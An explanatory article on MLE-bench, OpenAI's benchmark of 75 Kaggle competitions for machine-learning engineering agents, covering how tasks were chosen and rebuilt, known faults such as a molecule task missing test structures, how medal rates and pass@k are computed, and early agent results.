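# MLE-bench: how the benchmark for machine-learning engineering agents works, how to read its scores, and what it leaves out of real data-science work

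## What MLE-bench is and what it was built to measure

MLE-bench is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems do machine-learning engineering. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The AI system gets a competition's description and data, works alone for up to a day, and produces a file of predictions. Grading software then scores the file and finds where it would have ranked among the human competitors. The main score, the medal rate, is the percentage of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal on the original Kaggle leaderboard.

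Chan, Chowdhury and ten colleagues at OpenAI released MLE-bench on October 10, 2024, with the paper *MLE-bench* (2024). They presented the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### What a machine-learning engineer does

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote down. A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples, and the engineer has to arrange things so that those rules also work on cases outside the examples. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, define the job as everything between a dataset with a modelling goal and a program that runs: inspecting the data, choosing a model, designing a way to check it, debugging, and deciding where to spend computing time. They illustrate it with a Kaggle competition small enough to go through in full. (It is not one of the 75 in MLE-bench,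 but it has the same form.)

The task is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a particular rule, such as a ban on advertising. The competition supplies 2,029 comments as training data. Each row holds the comment, the rule, the name of the forum, example comments that do and do not break the rule, and the answer (1 for a violation, 0 for none). A separate file, the test set, holds more comments without the answers. The competitor estimates the probability that each of these comments breaks the rule, and the organisers score the estimates against the answers.

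The competition scores predictions by a measure called AUC, averaged over the rules. For a single rule, AUC is the chance that a randomly picked comment that broke the rule has a higher predicted probability than a randomly picked comment that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Jin and colleagues print a short solution written by an AI system. It uses an existing language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, measures how close the comment is to the rule and to each example, and adds a few simple features such as the number of web links. Then it fits a logistic regression, a formula that weights these measurements and turns them into a probability. Fitting chooses the weights that best reproduce the answers in the training data.

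A model's score on the comments used to fit it is a poor guide to how good it is, because it can do well on answers it has already seen. So the engineer sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, fits the model on the rest, and scores it on the validation set. The choice of validation set matters a good deal in this competition, because the test set includes rules that never occur in the training data. If the engineer set aside comments at random, nearly all of them would concern rules the model had just trained on, and the estimate would probably be too high. The printed solution therefore withholds all the comments about one rule, trains on the other rules, scores the model on the withheld comments, and repeats this for each rule. It then refits the model on all the training data and writes out its predictions for the test set.

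This dependence on unseen data also separates the work from most programming. As Jin and colleagues point out, a model has no pass-or-fail test like the ones for a function that sorts a list. It is scored on data nobody can look at yet. The engineer can only estimate that score by running training code, often for hours, and can only improve it by revising the code and running it again.

### Kaggle competitions, leaderboards and medals

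Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, describe the original idea as a time-limited contest to find the best solution to a given problem, judged by a specified metric, with medals, recognition and prize money as incentives. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counts 18.7 million submissions to Kaggle between 2010 and July 2026. Competitors show off their medals as professional credentials, and those who win enough of them earn the ranks of Expert, Master and Grandmaster.

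While a Kaggle competition is open, entrants can typically submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. Someone who keeps only the changes that raise the score will slowly fit the model to the quirks of the particular examples used to calculate it. *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a Packt handbook for competitors, explains that Kaggle addresses this by dividing the test set in two. One part determines the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the contest. The other determines the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until the end and decides the final ranking once Kaggle's staff have checked that entrants followed the rules. Chan and colleagues found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they compare AI systems with the private one.

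Medals go to the top of that final ranking, with cut-offs that depend on how many teams took part. A bronze requires a top 40% finish in a small field but a top 10% finish in a field of a thousand or more. A medal thus means that an entrant did well compared with the others in the competition, whatever the metric was. Medals can therefore be counted across competitions even when the scores have no meaningful average, as with an AUC on Reddit comments and an error in metres on satellite positions.

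In Kaggle's upload competitions, entrants run their own models and submit the predictions, while in its code competitions they submit the program and Kaggle runs it on hidden data. Yao notes that nobody can tell from an upload competition whether the process behind the predictions was ever validated, while a code competition exposes a process that fails to generalise. Kaggle has largely moved to the code format. Among competitions that award medals, Yao counts 26 upload competitions and no code competitions in 2016, against 3 and 24 in 2024. MLE-bench requires only a file of predictions, as an upload competition does, so a medal on it is direct evidence of the quality of the predictions but only indirect evidence of the quality of the program that made them.

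### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a dataset or train anything. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it run code, read the results and continue without a person. The software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and search procedure) is called the scaffold. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical loop. The scaffold prompts the model for code, runs the code, has the model write and run more code to evaluate the result, and feeds the output back so that the model can change its solution. The loop repeats until the agent has solved the problem.

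The scaffold has a large effect on the score. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three publicly available scaffolds. The medal rate was 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions that searches through a tree of candidate solutions. It was 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose scaffolds.

One reason was that agents in OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to keep improving their score for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until the time runs out or the tree holds 500 solutions. Another was that agents in MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled up the amount of text the model can take in at once.

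Changing the model while keeping the same scaffold made just as much difference. In AIDE, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 3.0% and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 16.9%, the best result in the paper. A medal rate therefore measures a particular model in a particular scaffold, and a statement such as "GPT-4o scores 8.7% on MLE-bench" is incomplete because it doesn't name the scaffold.

### Why OpenAI built it

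OpenAI's researchers mainly wanted to know how far AI could speed up AI research, rather than whether companies could hand over their data science to machines. Building a new language model takes a lot of machine-learning engineering. If agents could do that work, up to improving the code that trains them, models might improve much faster than they do with human researchers alone. Chan and colleagues think this could benefit health care, climate science and AI safety research. They also warn that if capabilities grow faster than people can understand their effects, developers may produce models capable of catastrophic harm before anyone knows how to secure and control them. The paper therefore offers MLE-bench as one measurement for AI companies' safety frameworks.

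OpenAI wanted tasks that resemble what machine-learning engineers do now and a way to compare the results with human performance, and Kaggle offered both. From 5,673 finished competitions, the team picked 75 by hand, covering text, images, sound, tables and more. Several had a purpose outside Kaggle. In one, competitors predict how quickly the molecules in a COVID-19 vaccine break down, and in another, the Vesuvius Challenge, they build a model that finds the ink in ancient scrolls. The 75 competitions offered $1,948,016 in prizes, an average of about $26,000 each. Each competition also had a leaderboard of human results, so OpenAI did not have to recruit and pay human experts for the comparison.

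In the paper's ethics statement, the team goes further and writes that a model that can solve a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. There is some basis for this, because winning medals in these competitions requires skills that researchers also need, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. The main reason for caution, also given in the paper, is that the competitions have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a clear metric, while AI research often starts with none of these. In their slides for ICLR, Chan and colleagues asked whether MLE-bench is representative of AI research, and answered that the real world is messier and that working out the problem is part of the challenge.

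The Reddit competition shows how much this leaves out. Before the competition opened, someone had to decide to predict rule violations, collect the comments, label each one reliably, and choose AUC per rule as the metric. After it closed, someone had to decide whether moderators should use the winning model. Competitors do only the work in between. Every task in MLE-bench is a curated task like this one, meaning that someone else settled the question, data and measure of success beforehand.

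### Earlier benchmarks of the same kind

Before MLE-bench, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on similar work. Its 13 tasks range from a standard image-classification dataset to recent research problems and Kaggle challenges. The agent starts from a simple solution that the benchmark provides, and succeeds if it improves on that baseline by at least 10%. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average, ranging from 100% on well-known older datasets to 0% on some Kaggle challenges that may have been newer than the model's training data. These successes are hard to interpret, because an agent may beat a weak baseline by 10% and still be far behind a competent person. MLE-bench gives the agent no starting solution and compares its results with people's.

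*DSBench* (2024), by Jing, Huang and colleagues, appeared a month before MLE-bench and partly resembles it, since it includes 74 Kaggle competitions. The other part is 466 questions from ModelOff, a contest in financial analysis with spreadsheets. The best agent answered 34% of these correctly, while people scored 64% on a sample. For the Kaggle part, Jing and colleagues wanted a program to split each dataset into four fifths for training and one fifth for testing, so they kept only competitions whose files fitted one simple pattern. Chan and colleagues, who converted each MLE-bench competition by hand, object that this rule excludes many interesting competitions with unusual formats.

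DSBench also scores agents differently. For each competition, it takes the agent's result *p*, a baseline result *b* and the best known result *g*, and computes (*p* − *b*)/(*g* − *b*), counting anything below zero as zero. It calls the average over all competitions the "relative performance gap", although a higher value is better. The best agent reached 34.74%, which means it covered that share of the distance from the baseline to the best known result on average. This percentage has no simple relation to a medal rate.

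The choice of competitions can matter as much as the formula. Weco AI, the company that makes AIDE, had reported that the agent beat more than half of the human competitors in a set of Kaggle competitions. When Chan and colleagues tested models from the time of that announcement on MLE-bench, the models beat the median competitor only about 10% of the time. The team took this as evidence that its own selection was harder.

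Agents quickly got better at MLE-bench. In late 2024 the best agent won medals in 17% of the competitions, and by early 2026, according to Jin and colleagues, the figure had passed 60%. Later in 2026, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported 80.0% in *Praxist* from their own evaluation, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported 70.7% in *Pro² Agent* with the usual 24 hours per competition and 76.0% with 48.

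By any reading, these agents now solve the "large fraction" of tasks mentioned in the 2024 ethics statement. But most people who see such a score have a more ordinary decision to make. They work for a hospital, an insurer or a shop, where the records contradict each other and nobody has agreed on what the model should predict, and they want to know what they can infer about that kind of work from an agent's medals on 75 curated tasks.

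## How a Kaggle competition becomes a benchmark task

The conclusions we can draw from those medals depend on which competitions OpenAI chose and how it prepared them. OpenAI left out most Kaggle competitions. It also had to rebuild nearly every one it kept, because Kaggle rarely publishes the test-set answers needed to grade an agent offline.

### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished competitions from Meta Kaggle, a public dataset of Kaggle's own records. They first dropped the community competitions, which any Kaggle user can set up and which get less vetting, leaving 586. They then reviewed these by hand and kept 75 for the benchmark, plus 7 more for people to use while developing an agent. At least two engineers vetted each competition in the final set.

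A competition had to meet these conditions:

- Winning a medal takes machine-learning skills that are still relevant today.
- The description is complete enough to work from, with no major ambiguity that only the discussion forum or outside material would clear up.
- Anyone can compute the metric on their own machine.
- The competition has finished, so it is unlikely to change.
- The dataset is not in wide use outside Kaggle.
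- The training and test data come from the same distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of cases in similar proportions.
- The end product is a CSV file, a plain-text table of predictions.
- Competitors don't have to download data from other websites.
- The dataset's licence allows its use in the benchmark.

The condition about use outside Kaggle exists because a language model may have memorised a famous dataset. In early experiments, the team gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, and the model reproduced several more.

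Only some of these conditions concern whether a competition tests engineering well. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues class the conditions on licences, file format and matching distributions as practical. These conditions make a competition easier to host and grade, but they also affect what kind of problem is included.

### Complexity ratings

The team rated each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding time spent training models. It rated 22 competitions low (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). The estimates are for an engineer working today, because newer methods and tools have made some older competitions easier. The team expects to revise the ratings as tools improve.

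A "sensible solution" may fall well short of a medal, so the complexity ratings are only a rough guide to how hard a medal is to win. On the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain with the benchmark's code, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.9% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.5% at medium and 11.7% at high. A much stronger agent, MLEvolve, did win medals less often as complexity rose, with rates of 80.3%, 57.9% and 42.2% in February 2026. The high group is small, so a single medal moves its rate by almost seven percentage points.

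The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite. Their data total 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for all 75 competitions, and one collection of skin-lesion images takes up 116 GB of the 158 GB. Ten of the 22 tasks involve images, while only four use tabular data, the rows and columns that most businesses keep. Anyone who runs Lite to learn how an agent would handle customer records is therefore relying mainly on four tasks.

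### The four parts of a task and the new test sets

Each task consists of a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the private leaderboard. The description is the text of the competition's web pages, often including deadlines and prizes. The team wrote new grading code to compute each competition's metric. The snapshot shows the score an entrant needed for each medal.

The dataset needed the most work. After a competition ends, the public can usually still download the data, but only the training set includes answers. In code competitions, most of the test data were never public. The team therefore made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%, and left the rest for the agent to train on. The team kept the original test set in the few cases where the organisers had released its answers after the competition, as with two contests on detecting toxic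 comments.

A tenth of the training data was not always a sensible amount to set aside for the new test set. The New York taxi fare competition has 55.4 million rides in its training data but only 9,914 in its original test set. A tenth would have made the new test set more than 500 times as large as the original, so the team took 9,914 rides instead.

How the data is split can matter more than how much is set aside for testing. If a dataset contains several scans of each patient and the scans are split at random, some patients will appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can do well by recognising the patient. The team avoided this in several competitions by moving whole patients, molecules or recordings into the test set. In the H&M competition, where the task is to predict what the retailer's customers will buy next week, the new test set is the last week of the original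 training period.

| Competition | Public data with answers | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxi fares | 55,423,848 rides | 9,914 rides |
| Molecular properties | 85,003 molecules | 10% of the molecules |
| H&M recommendations | 733 days of purchases | the last 7 days |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 176 patients | 10% of the patients |
| Kidney tissue | 8 images | 3 images |
| Vesuvius scrolls | 3 fragments | 1 fragment |

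The kidney and Vesuvius tasks differ considerably from the original competitions. Human competitors could train on eight kidney images, while an agent gets five. In the Vesuvius task, an agent trains on two scroll fragments instead of three, and its medal depends on how well it finds the ink in the third. Testing on a different fragment might well have changed the result.

To check that the new test sets resembled the old ones, the team confirmed that sample submissions and gold-level submissions got scores consistent with the human leaderboard. Sample submissions are files of placeholder predictions that show competitors the required format. Their scores would probably have shifted if a new test set had been much easier or harder than the original. The match is still only approximate, and Chan and colleagues say in their slides that comparisons with human results are "not apples-to-apples".

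### One competition from start to finish

The molecular properties competition, named champs-scalar-coupling in the benchmark's files, shows both how the procedure works and how it can go wrong. Four British universities ran it in 2019, with $30,000 in prizes. Competitors predicted the scalar coupling constant, which is the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists use it to work out the molecule's structure. It can be calculated from the positions of the atoms using quantum mechanics, but this may take days or weeks for one molecule, so a fast model that gives a close approximation would be useful.

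The competition passes most of the conditions easily. The question is precise, the metric takes a few lines of code and the result is a table of numbers. Use outside Kaggle is a closer call. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* reports that the organisers took their molecules from QM9, an established benchmark dataset in chemistry, but calculated the coupling constants themselves and knew of no existing dataset with such properties. OpenAI's team accepted the competition and rated its complexity medium.

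The organisers designed the metric to deal with a lopsided dataset. There are eight types of coupling, and the original test set had 811,999 examples of the commonest type but only 24,195 of the rarest. With a plain average, the commonest type could have swamped the others. Instead, the metric takes the mean absolute error *E* for each type and averages the logarithms:

score = (log *E*₁ + log *E*₂ + … + log *E*₈) / 8

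Lower scores are better. Because of the logarithm, a 10% cut in error improves the score equally for every type. OpenAI's grading code uses the same formula.

The organisers had divided their molecules at random, 65% for training and 35% for testing, and published answers only for the training part, which has 4,658,147 couplings in 85,003 molecules. OpenAI's preparation program makes a new test set from a random tenth of those molecules, about 8,500, and keeps all of a molecule's couplings in the same set. It removes the answers from the test file, stores them in a private folder for the grader, and writes a sample submission with zero as the prediction for every coupling. The agent trains on the other 76,500 or so molecules.

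The mistake is in the supporting files. The organisers had given competitors the structure of every molecule (the element and position of each atom), which they said was the only information competitors should need. They also supplied five extra tables, with quantities such as electric charges, for the training molecules only. OpenAI's program deletes the test molecules from all six tables, then stops with an error if any remain. This check is sensible for the five extra tables, but the test molecules' structures should have been kept. Without them, the agent has to predict interactions inside molecules whose shape it cannot see, with little information beyond the type of coupling and the index numbers of the two atoms.

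jvpoulos (2025), in *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures*, reported the problem on the code-sharing site GitHub eleven months after the benchmark's release and proposed a correction. One of the benchmark's maintainers agreed that the program was wrong. To try out the corrected data, jvpoulos fitted a quick model to a quarter of it and scored 0.58. The median human entry scored −0.95, and a bronze medal required −1.90. Undoing the logarithm turns these into typical errors of about 1.8, 0.39 and 0.15 hertz. A medal thus takes careful modelling even with the structures, and without them it is probably out of reach. An agent that fails this task may be perfectly good at the chemistry problem that people solved in 2019.

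The team's check with sample submissions could not have caught this, because the score of a file full of zeros depends only on the answers and the grading code, not on the input the agent receives. To catch it, someone would have had to attempt the task, or at least compare the prepared files with the description, which says that the extra tables cover only training molecules but doesn't say the same of the structures.

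### What the selection leaves out

Each condition for entry also excludes a kind of work. Because the description must be complete, the benchmark excludes problems that someone still has to define, and even those where competitors had to resolve a major ambiguity on the forum. Because software must be able to compute the metric, it also excludes results that people have to judge, such as a written analysis for a manager. The CSV requirement excludes working software as an end product, and the rule about downloads excludes the search for data.

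The condition about matching distributions excludes a common difficulty, which is that models often have to handle cases unlike those they trained on, for example when customers change or a hospital buys a new scanner. The Reddit competition's unfamiliar rules are another example. A test set drawn at random from its training comments would contain no unfamiliar rules, so the team would have had to reject such a competition or design a special split for it. The H&M task keeps a mild version of the problem, because the agent must predict a later week than any it has seen.

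The data are fairly clean because the organisers cleaned them before the competition opened, though none of the conditions requires clean data. For the molecules, they ran the quantum calculations and removed 42 molecules that contained no hydrogen and 14 with extreme values. During the competition, they discovered that some values in the extra tables were unreliable for 108 molecules, but left them unchanged because the effect was small. An agent working on MLE-bench may still encounter flaws like this.

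Chan and colleagues list clean data and clear metrics among the benchmark's limitations. Both result from using Kaggle competitions. Adding more competitions under the same rules would not change this, because a program can grade a task automatically only if someone has already chosen the metric and determined the correct answers.

### Known faults and the promised second version

Chan and colleagues list known problems with 11 of the 75 competitions in the code's README. Four leak the answers, and in three the human scores are so close together that a tiny improvement can decide a medal. The remaining four, including the competition with the missing molecules, have other faults in construction.

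Another is a speech-recognition contest with two faults in its test set. The preparation program leaves far more distinct labels in the answers than intended, so an agent that uses only the intended labels will presumably get some recordings wrong. The program also puts recordings of the same speakers in both the training and the test data. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2023) note in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* that many speech datasets reserve certain speakers for the test set, so that models are tested on voices they haven't heard. Recognising words is easier when the model already knows the speaker's voice. The extra labels therefore make the task harder while the shared speakers make it easier, and nobody can tell from a score which effect was larger.

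The other two faults look less serious. In a competition on catheter placement in chest X-rays, the sample submission lacks some of the required columns, which could mislead an agent that copies its format. In a competition on detecting neutrinos, the checksum does not match. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that lets users confirm they have the same data as everyone else. The mismatch leaves some doubt about whether two groups ran the same task, though it doesn't make the task harder.

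Each competition accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the medal rate, so these four could shift a score by about five points at most. That is small compared with the rise in medal rates since 2024, but it matters more for judging whether an agent has reached a ceiling, since a few of the missing medals may be impossible to win. Lite is more exposed to the full list of problems, which affects 5 of its 22 competitions: the one on catheters, three with closely bunched human scores, and one that leaks its answers.

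OpenAI has known about most of these faults for some time but has left them in place because correcting a task would make new scores incomparable with those already on the leaderboard. Chan and colleagues decided instead to collect the corrections into a second version and add a leaderboard column showing each score's version. They said the second version would appear in a separate repository, OpenAI's *Frontier Evals*. In November 2025 that repository held two other benchmarks, PaperBench, on replicating AI research papers, and SWE-Lancer, on freelance programming jobs, but not MLE-bench. In April 2026 the README still described version 2 as upcoming.

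Until a corrected version appears, Chan and colleagues ask anyone submitting to the leaderboard to include the faulty competitions in the overall score. The maintainer who confirmed that molecules were missing told submitters to ignore the problem. Someone testing an agent privately can get a better measurement by repairing the tasks first, but would also need to run the agent on the original files to compare it with published results.

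## How a run is carried out and scored

To compare a new score with published ones, an evaluator also has to give the agent a similar machine, the same amount of time and the same rules. Chan and colleagues describe a standard setup for this. They do not require it, but they ask anyone who departs from it to say so.

### The standard setup

The agent has 24 hours for each competition. It works on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, about 4 TB of disk space and one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. Large image and language models train very slowly without a GPU. Kaggle offers its users a free GPU with 16 GB, and many competitors also use their own hardware. Because agents' results vary widely between runs, Chan and colleagues recommend running the whole benchmark with at least three seeds.

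The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment that holds the competition's files and common machine-learning packages. The opening prompt gives the time limit and hardware and tells the agent to train a model, run it on the test set and save the predictions under a fixed file name. A file saved anywhere else receives no credit. In Chan and colleagues' own experiments, each scaffold also reminded the model at every turn how much time was left.

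The agent must not look up other people's solutions, and its predictions must come from a model that it has trained or set up for the task. It may not read the test examples and fill in the answers itself, because a language model might have memorised some of those answers. This rule makes sense for a test of engineering, but it forbids something that could be reasonable at work, where someone with 500 customer comments to sort might do best to have the language model read them.

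An agent on MLE-bench gets a checker instead of Kaggle's public leaderboard, and can use it any number of times. The checker reports whether a submission file is valid and returns an error message if it is not, but it gives no score, so the agent has to use its own validation set to find out whether a change has helped.

### Launching and grading a run

The evaluator first downloads and prepares all 75 datasets, which takes about two days. The evaluator then builds the container and starts the agent on a list of competitions, according to *Agents*, the guide in the benchmark's code repository. The software saves the agent's logs, code and predictions in a folder for each competition. One script gathers the prediction files, a grading command scores them against the hidden answers, and another script calculates the medal rate for each level of complexity and for all 75 competitions.

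To avoid wasting a run, an evaluator can first run the repository's dummy agent, which does no machine learning but checks, among other things, that an agent cannot read the test answers. It is also easy to launch a run without a GPU, because the evaluator has to switch it on in the settings.

Some evaluators will instead use Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has its own version of MLE-bench. Its default settings differ greatly from the standard setup: one processor, no GPU, one attempt per competition and at most 30 messages for the built-in agent. The command named after the benchmark runs only Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition outside the 75, unless the user chooses another list. A score from these defaults is weak evidence of how the same model would do in the standard setup.

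Inspect Evals also omits two competitions because Kaggle no longer lets new users accept their rules, a requirement for downloading the data. This reduces the full benchmark to 73 competitions and Lite to 20. Counting the missing two as failures could lower the medal rate by up to 2.7 percentage points on the full benchmark and 9.1 on Lite, so any report should say how many competitions the agent attempted.

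### From a score to a medal

Once the grading code has computed the competition's metric, it compares the result with the private leaderboard. The place needed for each medal depends on the number of teams:

| Number of teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | 10th place |
| 250–999 | 100th place | 50th place | 10th place, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |
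| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | 10th place, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, an agent has to match the team in 150th place for bronze, 75th for silver and 13th for gold (10 plus 0.2% of 1,500). With 90 teams, bronze requires 36th place, silver 18th and gold 9th.

A bronze medal is therefore harder to win in some competitions than in others. In competitions with 250 to 999 teams, a team must place 100th or better to win bronze, which is the top 40% of the smallest field but roughly the top 10% of the largest. Kaggle presumably set the cutoffs this way because larger fields contain more strong teams. Still, an agent that reliably beats two thirds of human competitors would win a medal in every competition with 90 teams but in none with 1,500.

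The benchmark's grading function, `rank_score()`, rounds the cutoff place for each medal down, so with 1,499 teams gold requires 12th place instead of 13th. An agent wins the medal if it matches or beats the score of the human team in that place. The agent doesn't push any human team down the ranking. A missing or invalid file receives no score and no medal.

Some of the 75 competitions did not award medals on Kaggle, but the grading code applies Kaggle's general medal rules to all of them. "Would have earned a medal" therefore means that the score met the threshold under those rules, even if the original competition offered no medals.

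### The medal rate and other measures

With 75 competitions and three seeds, the medal rate is a percentage of 225 attempts. For example, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.22 ± 1.18% for its agent. Three runs with 51, 53 and 54 medals, 158 in total, would give exactly this result. The ± figure is the standard error of the mean, which here reflects only how much the runs differ from one another.

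The medal rate includes failed attempts. If an agent runs out of memory in 20 competitions and wins medals in half of the other 55, its medal rate is about 37%, not 50%. For several leaderboard agents with missing runs, Chan and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

Researchers often report other measures alongside the medal rate. *MLEvolve* (2026), the paper on the agent of the same name, defines four of them:

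- the valid submission rate, the percentage of competitions in which the agent produced a file that the grader could score;
- the above-median rate, the percentage in which it beat half of the human competitors;
- the gold medal rate;
- the beat ratio, the average percentage of human competitors whose results the agent surpassed.

The beat ratio can be much higher than the medal rate. An agent that always matched the 160th-place team out of 1,500 would have a beat ratio of about 89% and a medal rate of zero.

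Counting medals discards most of the information in the grader's results. An agent that just reaches bronze gets the same credit as one that beats every human team. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested whether this matters by rescoring published runs from 27 agents on 74 of the competitions. Their score is 0 for a result no better than the human median, 1 for a result at the gold threshold, and higher for results above that threshold, up to a maximum of 3.

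The agent beat the gold threshold in 10.8% of the runs, so the medal rate ignores some real differences between results. But the alternative score was worse at distinguishing the best agents. It separated the top ten into three statistically distinct groups, while the medal rate separated them into four. Dong and colleagues attribute this to Kaggle's metrics, some of which produce extreme values that make an average less precise. Extreme values don't have this effect on a medal count, because even an exceptional result counts as only one medal.

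### Counting the best of several attempts

Chan and colleagues also measured how often an agent wins at least one medal when it can try a competition several times. This measure is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. The simplest way to find it would be to run the agent *k* times on each competition and see whether any attempt succeeded, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. Instead, they ran the agent *n* times, with *n* larger than *k*, and calculated what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain a medal. If *c* of the *n* runs won one, then for a single competition

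pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of groups in which every run failed. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the formula's value over all competitions.

Suppose an agent tries a competition 16 times and wins a medal 4 times. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 12/16, or 25%, which is the ordinary medal rate. For eight attempts, there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 runs, and 495 of them include only failed runs, so the formula gives 1 − 495/12,870, or about 96%.

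That 96% is an estimate from 16 runs. If the agent's true chance of a medal were one in four, eight new attempts would include at least one medal 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The formula is right on average, but its estimate for any one competition can be off by several percentage points.

OpenAI's o1-preview, run in the AIDE scaffold, earned a medal in 16.9% of the 75 competitions (about 13) when given one attempt at each, and in 34.1% (about 26) when given eight. GPT-4o in AIDE needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview in one. Extra attempts raised the scores because the agents earned medals in many competitions on only some of their attempts.

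In their ICLR slides, Chan and colleagues defend pass@k by arguing that, on tasks with an automatic metric, people can run many attempts and pick the best. This is true if they have a reliable way to tell which attempt is best. Pass@k relies on the hidden test answers for this, and nobody has those when making real predictions. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) distinguishes "self-selection", which reports the submission with the best validation score according to the agent, from "oracle selection", which reports the one with the best hidden test score. Only self-selection corresponds to what a user would get. A pass@8 figure is best read as an upper limit on what eight attempts could achieve with perfect selection, and it should not appear in the same column as an ordinary medal rate.

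### What the first agents scored

The 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show separately how the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the hardware and the time affected the result. To compare scaffolds and models, Chan and colleagues used 36 seeds for GPT-4o in AIDE, 16 for o1-preview in AIDE and three for each of the other agents. The table gives percentages of all attempts:

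| Agent | Produced a file | Valid file | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in AIDE | 98.4 | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-4o in AIDE | 70.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | 68.9 | 51.1 | 12.9 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in AIDE | 46.3 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-4o in OpenHands | 59.1 | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-4o in MLAB | 65.6 | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

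The online leaderboard has slightly different numbers for the same agents, such as 17.1% for o1-preview in AIDE and 1.6% for GPT-4o in MLAB. Papers that cite the 2024 results may use either set.

The most basic failure was an invalid file. GPT-4o in AIDE produced no usable predictions in 45% of its attempts. The prompts encouraged agents to use the checker, which would have caught many of these files, but the agents did not always do so.

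o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came more from producing valid files than from building better models. In the same scaffold, it won almost twice as many medals as GPT-4o and produced one and a half times as many valid files. Among valid files, 20% of o1-preview's won a medal, compared with 16% of GPT-4o's. This breakdown is rough because the competitions that only o1-preview finished may have been harder than average.

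In OpenHands, GPT-4o produced valid files about as often as in AIDE but won half as many medals. Many of the valid files from OpenHands and MLAB were probably first drafts, because agents in those scaffolds often stopped early.

All the agents planned poorly around the machine's limits. They ran commands that filled the memory or the disk, so the system killed the process and ended the run. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take, although AIDE stopped any program that ran for more than nine hours.

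These failures remained after OpenAI's team had modified all three scaffolds. For example, the team changed AIDE to treat any solution that produced no submission file as faulty, and rewrote MLAB's description of the tool that ends a run to discourage agents from using it too soon. Chan and colleagues concluded that a poor setup can easily lead people to underestimate a model. A low score from a hastily assembled agent is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the work.

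On tabular competitions, which use the kind of data found in ordinary business records, the four models in AIDE all had medal rates between 17.5% and 20.0%. The results for Claude and Llama are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.2 and 6.1 points, but there is no sign that o1-preview did better than the others. Its lead came from other kinds of data, such as images and text, though none of the four models won a medal in image segmentation or object detection.

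### More hardware and more time

For the hardware experiment, OpenAI's team ran GPT-4o in AIDE with no GPU, the standard single GPU and two GPUs. The medal rates were 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2%, respectively. The figures for no GPU and two GPUs come from three seeds each, with standard errors of 1.0 and 2.0 points, so the differences could easily be chance. The team read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

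Hardware can still matter on MLE-bench. The experiment tested one early agent that made poor use of its machine. An agent that trains large models, or several at once, has much more to gain from extra GPUs.

Extra time helped, but the gain was small relative to the time added. The team gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24, raised the limit on candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000, and graded the agent's current best solution every hour. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first few hours and added the rest slowly.

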